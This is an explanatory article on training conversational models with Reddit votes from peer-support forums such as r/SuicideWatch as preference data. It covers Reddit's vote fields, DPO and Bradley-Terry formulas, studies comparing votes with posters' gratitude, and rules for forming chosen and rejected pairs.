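# Votes from peer-support communities as preference data for conversational models

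## Peer-support communities, votes and preference training

A peer-support community is an online forum where people in distress describe their situation and other members, most of them without clinical training, reply. On many of these forums, readers can also vote replies up or down. The votes rank the replies, and researchers who train language models need such rankings as preference data, which records which of two replies is better. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used votes from one such community, r/SuicideWatch, as preference data to train a model to draft supportive replies.

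### Who posts, who answers, who votes

r/SuicideWatch belongs to Reddit, a discussion site that consists of topic forums, or subreddits. People with suicidal thoughts write there anonymously about what they are going through, and other users offer emotional support. Blue (2018), in *Males Find Specialized Support on SuicideWatch Subreddit*, put the number of subscribers at more than 96,000 in August of that year. The person who writes the post asking for support is the poster, and a human reply to the post is a comment. (A model's reply is a response, to keep the two apart.) Many posters come only once: *Temporal and diurnal variation in social media posts* counts 42,723 authors of posts on r/SuicideWatch, with a median of one post each. A commenter therefore often knows nothing about the poster beyond the post itself.

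Slate (2015) described the forum's support as ad hoc and largely untrained, with about half a dozen moderators at the time. One of them had volunteered on a suicide hotline for more than 15 years, and when she found the forum, she first thought somebody had to shut it down. She stayed, and checked the forum two or three times a day to encourage posters, remove unhelpful comments, answer private messages, point people to mental health resources and warn about trolls. Snyder, writing on a university course blog, lists abuse, pro-suicide comments and "tough love" among the things the forum's guidelines prohibit.

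Moderation affects the votes as well as the conversation. Once a moderator removes a comment, readers no longer see it and it stops collecting votes. The remaining scores mostly belong to comments that moderators left up or had not yet seen.

Any Reddit user can vote on a comment. Reddit asks users to vote on whether it contributes to the conversation and is on topic, but Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, point out that nobody enforces this and that users sometimes vote on whether they agree. Neither criterion is about support or safety. The poster has one vote like everyone else. Researchers cannot identify that vote because Reddit shows logged-in users only their own votes and, as *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) notes, does not publish when people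 voted.

### What Reddit counts and what it publishes

Suppose a student posts that he has failed an exam and cannot face telling his parents. One commenter acknowledges how heavy that must feel and asks whether he could tell a friend first. Another replies in one line that it will blow over. Both comments start with a score of 1 because Reddit automatically counts each commenter's own upvote. If 16 readers then upvote the first comment and 3 downvote it, its net score (upvotes minus downvotes) is 1 + 16 − 3 = 14. If 2 readers upvote the second and none downvote it, its net score is 3.

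Votes also affect who sees a comment. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports that Reddit's default order at the time, "best", sorted comments under the same parent by their ratio of upvotes to downvotes, and that readers saw only the top 200 unless they asked for more. Position and net score are therefore related but not identical. Reddit can also collapse a comment because its score is low. A comment that does well early gets more readers, who can then cast more votes.

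Papers in this field speak of "upvotes and downvotes" as if both numbers were there for the taking. For comments they are not. Reddit publishes a schema for developers, a list of the data fields attached to every post and comment, and these are the fields that concern votes:

| Field | What it holds for a comment |
|---|---|
| `score` | the current total score |
| `ups` | the same number as `score` |
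| `downs` | always 0 |
| `controversiality` | 1 if Reddit considers the comment controversial |
| `score_hidden` | true while the current user cannot see the score |

The `controversiality` flag is the only indication of how the votes split. Blumer and Kleinberg explain that it marks comments whose share of upvotes is close to one half.

Reddit used to show upvote and downvote counts, but it altered them in a practice known as vote fuzzing, which was aimed at spammers. Only the difference between the two counts was accurate. Reddit's *JSON*, an older guide to the same data, gives the example of a post with five upvotes and three downvotes, which the site might display as 23 and 21, or as 12 and 10. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) dates the end of the displayed totals to July 2014. Chad Birch, a Reddit employee, explained the change in a thread covered by The Daily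 Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system*. He said that accurate counts would have made the anti-cheating mechanisms easy to work out, and that false ones kept leading people to wrong conclusions. Reddit replaced the totals on posts with a percentage of upvotes, but did not replace those on comments.

The sources disagree on whether even the net score is exact. The older guide calls it correct, Blumer and Kleinberg write that some fuzzing applies, and *Something's Brewing!* treats it as noisy. None of them gives the size of the noise, so a lead of a point or two deserves little weight.

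Losing the separate counts matters for training data in two ways. First, a Reddit comment starts with a score of 1, so a net score of 14 can come from 13 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 113 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Second, a low score usually means that few readers voted. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016) found that 91% of all Reddit comments in its study period had a positive score, 5% had a negative score and 5% had a score of zero. Pew thought that a zero might mean no votes at all, but a comment that nobody else votes on stays at 1 and so is counted in the 91%. These figures cover the whole site, not support forums in particular, but they suggest that readers more often passed over a comment near the bottom of a thread than rejected it.

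Some of the loose wording probably comes from tools such as PRAW, a programming library for reading Reddit, which defines a comment's score as "the number of upvotes". Kim and colleagues list upvotes, downvotes and scores among the data they collected. If they drew the comments from Reddit's current interface, the downvote field contained no information. This would not affect their selection of comments, which uses the score, but it would weaken any claim that the community rejected a low-scoring comment.

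### From imitation to preference

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The product of these probabilities over a whole reply $y$ to a post $x$ is the probability that the model generates exactly that reply. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises this probability for replies that someone has picked as good examples. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

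$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the reply, and the logarithm is natural. Votes can enter here as a filter: the researcher keeps the high-scoring comments and discards the rest. The model learns to imitate what is left. It gets no examples of what to avoid.

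A preference pair supplies the missing contrast by combining a post $x$ with two replies to it, a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$. In the exam thread, the comment with 14 points would be chosen and the comment with 3 points rejected, if the difference exceeds the margin the researcher requires.

To turn pairs into a training signal one needs a model of how preferences arise, and the usual choice is the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. It supposes that every reply has a hidden quality $r(x, y)$, the reward, and that the chance of a judge preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

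$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_c \succ y_r$ means that the judge prefers the chosen reply. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 1 gives about 0.73. Bradley and Terry had in mind a judge who compares two things side by side, but Reddit's readers vote on single comments. Possibly no one who upvoted the first comment in the exam thread read the second.

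One way to use the Bradley-Terry model is to train a separate reward model, which gives any reply a score, and then to train the language model to score highly. The second stage includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model from before this training, and the number $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the reward model with some algebra. For any given reward, the language model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty is

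$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over every possible reply. But it depends only on the post. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and $Z(x)$ cancels, because both replies answer the same post. (Two comments from different threads would not allow this.) With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one pair is

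$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

The gap $\Delta$ measures how much more the chosen reply has gained in log-probability than the rejected one since training began.

Kim and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. Before the first training step, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so both ratios are 1, $\Delta$ is 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Once training has raised $\Delta$ to 20, $\beta \Delta$ is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. A $\Delta$ of 20 multiplies the odds of the chosen reply against the rejected one by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, but the change per token is modest when the replies are long. If both replies run to 200 tokens, it is enough for each token of the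 chosen one to become about 5% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 5% less.

The same gap can also arise when both replies become less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen reply falls by 5 and that of the rejected reply falls by 25, $\Delta$ is again 20 and the loss is again 0.313, although the model has become less likely to write the reply that readers liked. Kim and colleagues add a negative log-likelihood term to the loss. When such a term is applied to the chosen reply, it is the same as the SFT loss and discourages the model from lowering that reply's probability.

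The vote enters the formula only through the researcher's decision about which comment is the chosen one. A pair with net scores of 14 and 3 therefore has the same weight in the loss as a pair with net scores of 400 and 3.

### Why votes, and what has to hold

Researchers commonly get preference pairs by paying people to compare replies. For mental health support, the suitable judges would be clinicians or experienced counsellors, and Kim and colleagues describe expert labels in this field as costly, sensitive and hard to collect at scale. Labels from another language model are cheap, but they may not reflect how community members judge support. Because votes already exist, Kim and colleagues could gather over 310,000 pairings of a post with a comment from r/SuicideWatch alone without asking anyone for ratings. Research on votes in general has used far larger datasets. In *The Language of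 Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied what earns approval in 11 million posts from 100 subreddits. They also observe that platforms treat collective ratings as a proxy for quality when deciding what to show.

Votes are also appealing because they come from people reading a real plea for help where it was posted. Kim and colleagues add that r/SuicideWatch has strong moderation and firm norms about how to answer, which they take as a reason to trust its votes as a proxy for how helpful members find a comment.

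It is a long way from there to a model that answers people in distress well. Kim and colleagues adopt the first of the following claims as their premise and do not lay out the others as a chain, but the case for training on votes needs all five:

1. A higher net score means that readers found the comment more supportive.
2. The preference pairs preserve that order, so that the chosen comment really is the more supportive of the two.
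3. What readers approve is safe for the poster, who may be in a far worse state than the people voting.
4. Training passes this quality on to the model, and not merely some feature that tends to accompany it, such as length.
5. Human raters who read the model's responses can confirm that the quality is there.

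## What an upvote on a supportive comment expresses

Reddit counts upvotes without recording the reasons for them. Researchers who train on votes read the score as a sign of supportiveness, and that word covers at least four different things:

- Bystander approval: readers other than the poster think well of the comment, for whatever reason.
- The poster's own reaction: the person who asked for support welcomes the comment, for instance by thanking the commenter or taking up a suggestion.
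- Professional quality: a clinician or trained counsellor would call the comment good practice.
- Later benefit: days or months afterwards, the poster is better off than they would have been without the comment.

Votes measure bystander approval almost by definition, since the poster has only one vote among many. Whether they also track the other three is an empirical question.

### Three comments on one post

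Suppose three more people comment on the post by the student who has failed an exam and cannot face telling his parents. The first tells him that no exam ever defined anybody and that he is stronger than he knows. That comment reaches a net score of 60, and he does not answer it. The second explains that many universities offer a resit in late summer and that the exams office can confirm the deadline. That comment gets 2 points, and the student replies that he had no idea, thanks the commenter and says he has just emailed the office. The third asks how he has been sleeping since the results came out and whether he has felt this low before, and mentions the student counselling service. That comment stays at its starting score of 1 and he does not answer it, but a counsellor reading the thread might well pick it as the best of the three.

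A researcher who builds preference pairs from votes would label the slogan as chosen over both other comments. One who used the student's thanks would choose the resit advice, and one who used the counsellor's opinion would choose the question about sleep. Any of the three could have helped the student most in the long run. The slogan may have helped him through the evening, or he may have rung the counselling service three weeks later and never told the forum.

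Some readers may have upvoted the slogan because they agreed with it, others because it was well put or because they needed to hear it themselves. These are all reasonable uses of a vote. The slogan suits all these readers because it applies to nearly everyone, whereas the resit advice is useful only to one student dealing with one exams office.

### Votes and the poster's own words

For real threads, Alghamdi, Kumarage and colleagues (2025), in *REDDITESS*, set votes beside what posters themselves wrote. Their dataset, RedditESS, comes from subreddits on anxiety, depression, stress, post-traumatic stress disorder and general mental health. At its core are 8,503 comments that the poster replied to. Each comment has three labels, which can be positive or negative:

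| Signal | What makes a comment positive | Positive comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poster's edits | In an edit to the post, or in a comment under it, the poster speaks well of the support received | 5,102 | 60% |
| Community votes | The net score is 2 or more, and Reddit does not flag the comment as controversial | 7,147 | 84% |
| The poster's reply | The reply to this comment contains an expression of thanks, and a sentiment classifier scores it above 0.75 out of 1 | 3,927 | 46% |

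The edit label applies to the whole thread. If the poster adds a line thanking everyone, every comment under the post is labelled positive, so the label could not distinguish the slogan from the resit advice.

Votes and replies both concern single comments, and the overall rates are enough to show that they often disagree. Readers voted up 7,147 comments, but only 3,927 comments had a reply that counted as grateful. So readers voted up at least 3,220 comments (38% of the total) whose reply did not count as grateful.

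The counts also limit how often votes and replies can disagree. All three labels are positive for 2,464 comments, and exactly two are positive for another 3,268. Outside the 2,464, only 2,638 comments have a positive edit label, so for at least 3,268 − 2,638 = 630 comments the two positive labels must be votes and reply. Votes and replies are therefore both positive for at least 2,464 + 630 = 3,094 comments, and they disagree on at most 4,886, or 57%. Two unrelated labels with these rates would disagree on about 53%. The published totals are consistent both with votes that are unrelated to the poster's gratitude and with votes that follow it as closely as the two rates permit.

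Part of the gap arises because the label for gratitude is stricter than the label for votes. An upvote from one extra reader is enough for a positive vote label, while a reply must both contain a word of thanks and score high on sentiment. Alghamdi and colleagues set a low threshold for votes because popular comments can bury good ones, and a high threshold for sentiment to exclude borderline or sarcastic thanks. But a poster who writes "thank you, today is still awful" would probably fail on sentiment, and one who writes "I just booked an appointment" uses no word of thanks, though neither has rejected the comment. On a mental health forum the rule probably misses a good deal of real appreciation, so 46% is better understood as the share of comments that drew conspicuous gratitude.

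Alghamdi and colleagues combine the labels by majority into a single label for effective support, which three expert annotators checked on a sample. The researchers mention that comments that simply joined in with the poster's bleak mood were labelled effective because they were what the poster wanted to hear. A counsellor might well rate such comments lower, so the poster's reaction can't replace a professional judgement of quality either.

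Replies from the original posters are also scarce. RedditESS covers only posts that had been edited by their posters, which suggests these posters were fairly engaged, yet they left 51,159 of 59,666 comments (86%) without a reply. Silence is hard to interpret because the same comment can apparently draw different reactions from different posters. In *Associations Between Support-Seekers' Cross-Community Interactions and Their Engagement with Received Comments*, Tan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 30 health communities on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese discussion platform, where posters wrote 302,770 replies to 845,397 comments. Posters who had been active in many other communities were less likely to answer a comment, but when they did, they expressed more willingness to act on it. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Peng and colleagues on a depression community, in which experienced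 posters were generally less satisfied with the comments they received.

In *Engagement Patterns of Peer-to-Peer Interactions on Mental Health Platforms*, Sharma, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) found that users of TalkLife, an online mental health forum, stayed longer when they had back-and-forth exchanges with the people who answered them. This suggests that a poster's reply is more than politeness, although people may also stay on a support forum because they still need help.

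### What readers reward

Researchers have studied what earns votes on Reddit in general much more closely than what earns them on support forums. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal and colleagues compared posts in the top quarter of their subreddit's scores for the month with lower-scoring posts from the same subreddit and day. They controlled for the author's record and the time of posting, and reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio multiplies the odds of a high score, which are the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one. If a post has a 25% chance of a high score, its odds are 1 to 3. An odds ratio of 1.43 raises that chance to 32%, and a ratio of 0.71 lowers it to 19%.

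For an increase of one standard deviation, the ratio is 1.43 for how much a post invites broad discussion rather than asks for narrow help, 1.40 for how easy it is to read, and 0.71 for its share of questions. The ratios are close to 1 for hostile language, as measured by a toxicity classifier (0.95), and for tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" (0.97). On this scale, how a post was written made far more difference than whether it was hostile. Goyal and colleagues call the effects causal on the assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both the wording and the score. They take a high score as a sign of approval, not as a guarantee of accuracy or quality.

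The figures are for posts and may not apply to comments written to someone in distress. If readers of those comments also prefer confident statements, that preference would count against the question about sleep in the exam thread, and could also count against wording that helps. *What Makes Digital Support Effective?* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) found that people's mental health outcomes were better when supporters emphasised their autonomy, and that some behaviours, including persuading, harmed depression and anxiety outcomes. Supporters often show respect for someone's autonomy with tentative wording such as "you might" or "would it help if". Nobody has shown that readers of support forums mark such wording down, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that comments with more upvotes help more.

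*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a comment's text predicts its score, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about games, science, politics, practical advice and general questions. None was a peer-support forum. Half of the comments came from the top 5% of their subreddit's scores and half from the bottom 70%. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, where 0.5 is chance.

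The best model the researchers trained for the task scored 0.74. The best score without training was 0.62, from OpenAI's GPT-4o when its prompt included a description of the subreddit and the comment's parent. With only a plain prompt, the general-purpose models missed more than 80% of the comments that the communities had valued. In the errors the researchers read, GPT-4o had often rejected short, witty or mildly profane comments and favoured ones that showed visible effort. The newest model they prompted was GPT-5-mini, and later ones may do better. Ranking comments by how free of toxicity they were scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance, so approval is evidently not the same as politeness.

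*VASTU* presents approval as specific to each community, but the results from its strongest model support this only modestly. The model averaged 0.74 when trained separately for each subreddit and reached 0.73 when trained on all 15 together. Either the features of a comment that predict approval are mostly the same across these communities, or the pooled model can identify a comment's community from its text.

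Much of the score does not come from the text. Even when comparing the top 5% with the bottom 70%, the best model ranked about one pair in four incorrectly, and the researchers list visibility, timing and bandwagon effects among the factors that distort the score. The task gets harder when the gap is narrower. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025) trained models to distinguish the top quarter of scores from the bottom half in three subreddits. The models averaged 0.75 for posts and 0.60 for comments.

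Lambert and colleagues built these predictions into a tool for moderators, with labels ranging from "highly desirable" to "highly undesirable". They later called the labels a limitation, because a moderator could mistake a forecast of votes for a judgement of quality, and recommended wording such as "likely to be well received". It is easy to make the same mistake with training data by treating the comment with more votes as the better response.

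### Writing for a community's approval

Recognising what a community approves of is a different task from writing it. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on preference pairs from 187 subreddits about finance, science, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Their method, ComPO, puts the subreddit's name before every post during both SFT and DPO, so the model can learn that different communities prefer different answers to similar questions.

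GPT-4 then compared pairs of responses and judged which one would get more upvotes in the subreddit. ComPO won 55% to 62% of the comparisons, depending on the topic, against a model trained the same way without the subreddit names. When the researchers gave ComPO the name of a random subreddit from the same topic, its responses won only 41% to 48% of the time against those it wrote for the right one. SFT with the names but without DPO made little difference except in history, which suggests that the model needed the rejected comments to learn how communities differ.

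Human raters also preferred ComPO's responses, though less decisively, choosing them in 46.5% of cases and the other model's in 37.1%, with ties allowed. Kumar and colleagues had looked for raters who resembled the members of eight subreddits, and asked those who did not know a subreddit to browse it for five to ten minutes first. The human results were mixed on the history subreddits, where GPT-4's ratings had shown the largest gain.

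The human raters and GPT-4 both judged which response would get more upvotes, so the wrong community made responses worse only in the sense that they were less likely to be popular. The experiments are good evidence that votes hold information about particular communities and that a model can learn to use it, but nobody judged whether a response was good for the person who had asked.

### Benefit to the poster

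To find out whether comments help, researchers have to follow posters over time. According to *Bursts of Activity* (2020), earlier studies had looked either at single threads or at periods of months and years, and little was known about periods of intermediate length.

Saha and Sharma (2020), in *Causal Factors of Effective Psychosocial Outcomes in Online Mental Health Communities*, studied 38,977 TalkLife users over time. They had no diagnoses or questionnaires, so they built a measure of psychosocial health from what each user wrote and did on the platform. It includes the proportion of positive and negative emotion words, the share of posts in which classifiers found signs of depression, anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts or psychosis, and how much the user posted and answered others.

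They then worked backwards from the outcome, as epidemiologists do in a case-control study. They picked out the users who had improved most and those who had improved least, sorted them into groups of similar people, and compared the comments they had received. For some feature $T$ of those comments, such as their average length, the difference within a group $w$ is

$$E[T \mid Y = 1, W = w] - E[T \mid Y = 0, W = w],$$

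where $Y = 1$ stands for the most improved users, $Y = 0$ for the least improved, and $W$ for the characteristics that define the groups. Adding up these differences over all groups shows which features set the two kinds of user apart.

Adaptability mattered most. The most improved users had received comments closer to the topic of their posts and to their own way of writing. Diversity and style of language also mattered, as did length, possibly because longer comments have more room for these qualities. The number of comments and how quickly they arrived made no significant difference.

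Saha and Sharma report these differences without referring to votes, but their results fit poorly with how votes accumulate. Kumar and colleagues point out that early comments get more upvotes on average because more people see them, yet faster replies had no measurable benefit for TalkLife users. The slogan in the exam thread is also hardly adapted to the post it answers, since it would fit under almost any other.

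But the measure of benefit is also a proxy, since people can write more cheerfully without feeling better. Someone who is already recovering may also write posts that are easier to answer well, so the improvement could explain the comments. Sorting users into similar groups only partly guards against this. The study covers only people who joined after the start of 2016, were still posting in 2018 and had posted at least 15 times. Many people post on r/SuicideWatch only once, which leaves no later language to measure, so whether a comment helped them will usually remain unknown.

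### Is approval worth learning in itself?

Training on votes can be defended even if all this is true and votes express only approval. Many of the people who read a comment on r/SuicideWatch are not the original poster, but some of them are probably in a similar state or have been, and an upvote from one of them can mean "this would have helped me". The model will also be answering strangers in the future rather than the original poster. A few dozen readers who have experienced distress themselves may represent those strangers better than a single poster on a bad evening, who may not reply to anyone.

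Members may also know things that professionals overlook. Alghamdi and colleagues observe that the single word "hugs" can mean a lot to a poster, though a comment would probably earn no credit for it on a clinical checklist. Some evidence also suggests that the habits of a well-run community are worth copying. Wadden, August and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations*, studied about 7,000 online conversations and found that taking part in group discussions improved people's psychological perspective, especially when the discussions were moderated. The study looked at whole conversations, though, and the most popular comments may not have caused the improvement.

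The defence depends on voters resembling the person in distress, and because voting is open and anonymous, nobody knows how many do. Bystanders are not at risk themselves, and they rarely find out if a comment doesn't help or makes matters worse. They can tell whether it sounds warm and well put, which has some value, but they can do that without understanding the poster's situation.

More votes do not fix this, because they even out the quirks of individual readers but not what those readers have in common. The comment was not written for bystanders, so they have little reason to upvote advice fitted to one person's circumstances, and the count is likely to favour comments with something for everyone. Kumar and colleagues warn that a model trained on a community's preferences can marginalise members who differ from the majority. On a support forum, such a member may be the one in most trouble.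 A majority can also approve of harmful advice.

The published RedditESS totals are not enough to show how serious the objection is for training. Preference pairs come from within a thread, so a better test would take threads in which the poster replied to two comments but was grateful for only one, and count how often that comment also had the higher net score. A result near 90% would remove much of the worry, at least for posters who reply. If it were near 50%, a model trained on the pairs would be learning what appeals to the audience.

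## How scores are turned into chosen and rejected responses

Reddit publishes one net score for each comment, while DPO needs two replies to the same post, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Researchers get from one to the other by very different rules, and a single thread can give ten pairs under one rule and one pair under another. To compare them, suppose a nurse posts that she has started crying on the way home from night shifts and does not know how to explain this to her partner. Five people comment, and a researcher collects the scores a week later:

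| Comment | Time after the post | Net score | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 minutes | 48 | Tells her that she is stronger than she knows |
| B | 20 minutes | 31 | Says that night shifts did the same to the commenter, and that it passed |
| C | 3 hours | 33 | Suggests a first sentence she could say to her partner |
| D | 6 hours | 2 | Asks how long this has been going on and mentions the hospital's staff counselling |
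| E | 8 hours | −3 | Tells her that everybody finds work tiring |

### The higher score wins

The simplest rule is to sort the comments by net score and pair each one, as the chosen response, with every comment below it as the rejected response. The nurse's thread sorts into A, C, B, D, E. With $n$ comments and no ties, this gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so five comments give ten. A thread with 100 comments would give 4,950 pairs, all about one person's situation, which is a good reason to take only a few pairs per post.

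In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic sampled one pair of comment chains from each Reddit post. They wanted a large amount of data to train a reward model on before fine-tuning it on smaller sets of human judgements. The two chains were identical except for the last comment, and the chain whose last comment had more upvotes was labelled as better. From the nurse's thread, they might have drawn A and E, which are 51 points apart, or C and B, which are 2 points apart. The label would not have shown the size of the gap. If they had drawn two replies to comment C, C would have been part of the context. Their 1.1 million training pairs came from about 50 subreddits that they believed had the best data. A few of these deal with relationships and social skills, but none is a mental health forum.

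For StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, the same researchers did not use the votes directly. They gave each answer the score

$$s = \mathrm{round}\big(\log_2(1 + u)\big) + a,$$

where $u$ is the number of upvotes and $a$ is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. If $u$ was negative, the answer got −1. Two answers could form a pair only if these scores differed.

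If the nurse's thread were on StackExchange, A would score 6, B and C would both score 5, D would score 2 and E would score −1. B and C now tie, so nine pairs remain. The rounding acts as a margin that widens as votes increase. An answer with one upvote beats an answer with none, but all answers with 22 to 44 upvotes count as equal.

The logarithm also affects how much the asker's opinion counts. Acceptance adds one point, which is equivalent to doubling $1 + u$, so an accepted answer with 33 upvotes scores the same as an unaccepted one with 67. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts acceptance as only one more upvote, which would take the answer from 33 to 34. Reddit has no field for acceptance. A researcher who wanted to count the poster's thanks as an equivalent would have to decide how many other users' votes those thanks are worth, and these two precedents differ widely.

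*WorldPM* uses a rule close to the one for Reddit pairs. The researchers collected posts from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. For each post, they randomly sampled two responses with different net votes and treated the one with more as chosen and the other as rejected. After comparing the three sources, they built their main dataset of about 15 million pairs from StackExchange alone.

Askell and colleagues added a step that splits each pair into two separate judgements. For A over C, the model learns that the label "good" suits A better than "bad", and that "bad" suits C better than "good". They found that this made later fine-tuning more effective, possibly because a crude division into good and bad is easier to revise than a detailed ranking. The step would be questionable for a support forum. C has 33 points and gives practical advice, but it would become an example of a bad comment only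 because it happened to be paired with A.

### Allowing for time

A's lead over C could be due to its content, or to its head start of almost three hours. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta released in 2022, addresses this with timestamps. It consists of Reddit comments from 18 subject areas, and comment $i$ beats comment $j$ only if

$$s_i > s_j \quad \text{and} \quad t_i > t_j,$$

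where $s$ is the net score and $t$ is the time of posting. A later comment has had less time to collect votes, so if it leads anyway, the extra time cannot be the reason.

In the nurse's thread, only C over B meets both conditions. The other nine pairs fail because the higher-scoring comment was posted earlier. On average, about half of all pairs would qualify if scores were unrelated to posting time, and none would if earlier comments always scored higher.

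The rule also prevents the first comment in a thread from being chosen, since nothing came before it, so A, the readers' favourite, can appear only as a rejected comment. The last comment, E, can never be rejected. It is the only comment that readers voted below zero, and a model trained on these pairs would learn nothing from its negative score.

The surviving pair is also uncertain. C's two-point lead is small enough to come from chance or Reddit's vote fuzzing. Posting time is only a rough guide to how many people saw a comment, so C may also have been posted just before most readers reached the thread. Researchers cannot check this without knowing when the votes were cast.

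### Requiring a margin

One protection against small, accidental leads is a minimum difference in net score. Kim and colleagues set this margin at 15 for r/SuicideWatch. Applied by itself to the nurse's thread, a margin of 15 leaves eight of the ten pairs:

| Pair | Difference | Log-scaled scores | Later comment leads | Margin of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 17 | kept | dropped | kept |
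| A over C | 15 | kept | dropped | kept |
| A over D | 46 | kept | dropped | kept |
| A over E | 51 | kept | dropped | kept |
| C over B | 2 | dropped | kept | dropped |
| C over D | 31 | kept | dropped | kept |
| C over E | 36 | kept | dropped | kept |
| B over D | 29 | kept | dropped | kept |
| B over E | 34 | kept | dropped | kept |
| D over E | 5 | kept | dropped | dropped |

The margin removes the one pair that the timestamp rule keeps, so a researcher who applied both would get no pairs from this thread. In all eight pairs that pass the margin, the chosen comment is also the earlier one. The numbers are invented, but real threads probably show the same tendency, because if early comments collect more votes, a large lead is more likely to belong to an early comment. A margin guards against random error but doesn't correct for the advantage of being posted early. It may even select the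 pairs where that advantage affected the scores most.

A fixed margin also favours posts that many people read. If the best comment under a post has 12 points and the worst has 1, no pair of comments can reach the 15-point margin, however clearly the few readers agreed. Posts that attracted little attention therefore drop out of the preference data, although the people who wrote them may have needed a good answer just as much. The same difference can also mean different things. Leads of 48 to 33 and 16 to 1 are both 15 points, but on the logarithmic scale the first is one step and the second is three.

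Wang and colleagues tested whether pairs with larger score gaps make better training data. They grouped StackExchange pairs by score gap (1–2, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more) and compared reward models trained on each group. They found no significant differences between the groups. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, the group with the smallest gaps scored 79.9, while the others scored 84.2 to 85.5. On RM-Bench, a similar test, the group with the smallest gaps scored highest, at 75.2, and the group with the largest gaps scored lowest, at 71.1.

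This is evidence against requiring a wide margin, at least for technical questions, where a reader can often tell whether an answer is correct. On a support forum there is usually no correct answer, and a lead of one or two points may be less informative. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on support forum data. If the result carried over, a margin of 15 would discard most of the available pairs for little gain.

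### Keeping the size of the lead

Ordinary DPO treats all pairs that pass a margin alike. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) introduces vote-based preference optimization (VPO), which keeps all pairs but replaces the verdict that the first reply is better with an estimate of the probability that a reader would prefer it.

Let $\theta$ be this unknown probability, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the numbers of votes for the two replies. Before any votes arrive, Cho and colleagues describe $\theta$ with a Beta distribution, a standard way of spreading belief over the values between 0 and 1, with both of its parameters equal to $c$. With $c = 1$, which they used, every value of $\theta$ is equally likely at the start. If each vote is an independent choice between the two replies, the updated distribution is again a Beta distribution, with parameters $v_1 + c$ and $v_2 + c$. Its mean is the estimate:

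$$\hat\theta = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}.$$

In effect, each reply starts with $c$ imaginary votes. With $c = 1$, if the first reply has 3 real votes and the second has 1, the estimate for the first is $(3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.667$. If they have 300 and 100, it is $301/402 = 0.749$. The first reply has 75% of the real votes in both cases, but four votes are weak evidence, so the imaginary votes pull that estimate further towards one half. A larger $c$ pulls both estimates closer to one half. With $c = 10$, they would be 0.542 and 0.738.

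The estimate then enters the loss as a soft label, a label that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With the gap $\Delta$ and the constant $\beta$ defined as before, the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{VDPO}} = -\hat\theta \log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1 - \hat\theta) \log \sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

With $\hat\theta = 1$ the second term vanishes and the formula is the DPO loss again. That loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so a pair never stops pushing the two replies further apart. With a soft label the loss is lowest at a definite point, where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = \hat\theta$. This means

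$$\beta\Delta = \log \frac{v_1 + c}{v_2 + c},$$

which is 0.69 for 3 votes against 1 and 1.09 for 300 against 100. Beyond that point, the pair pulls the replies back together.

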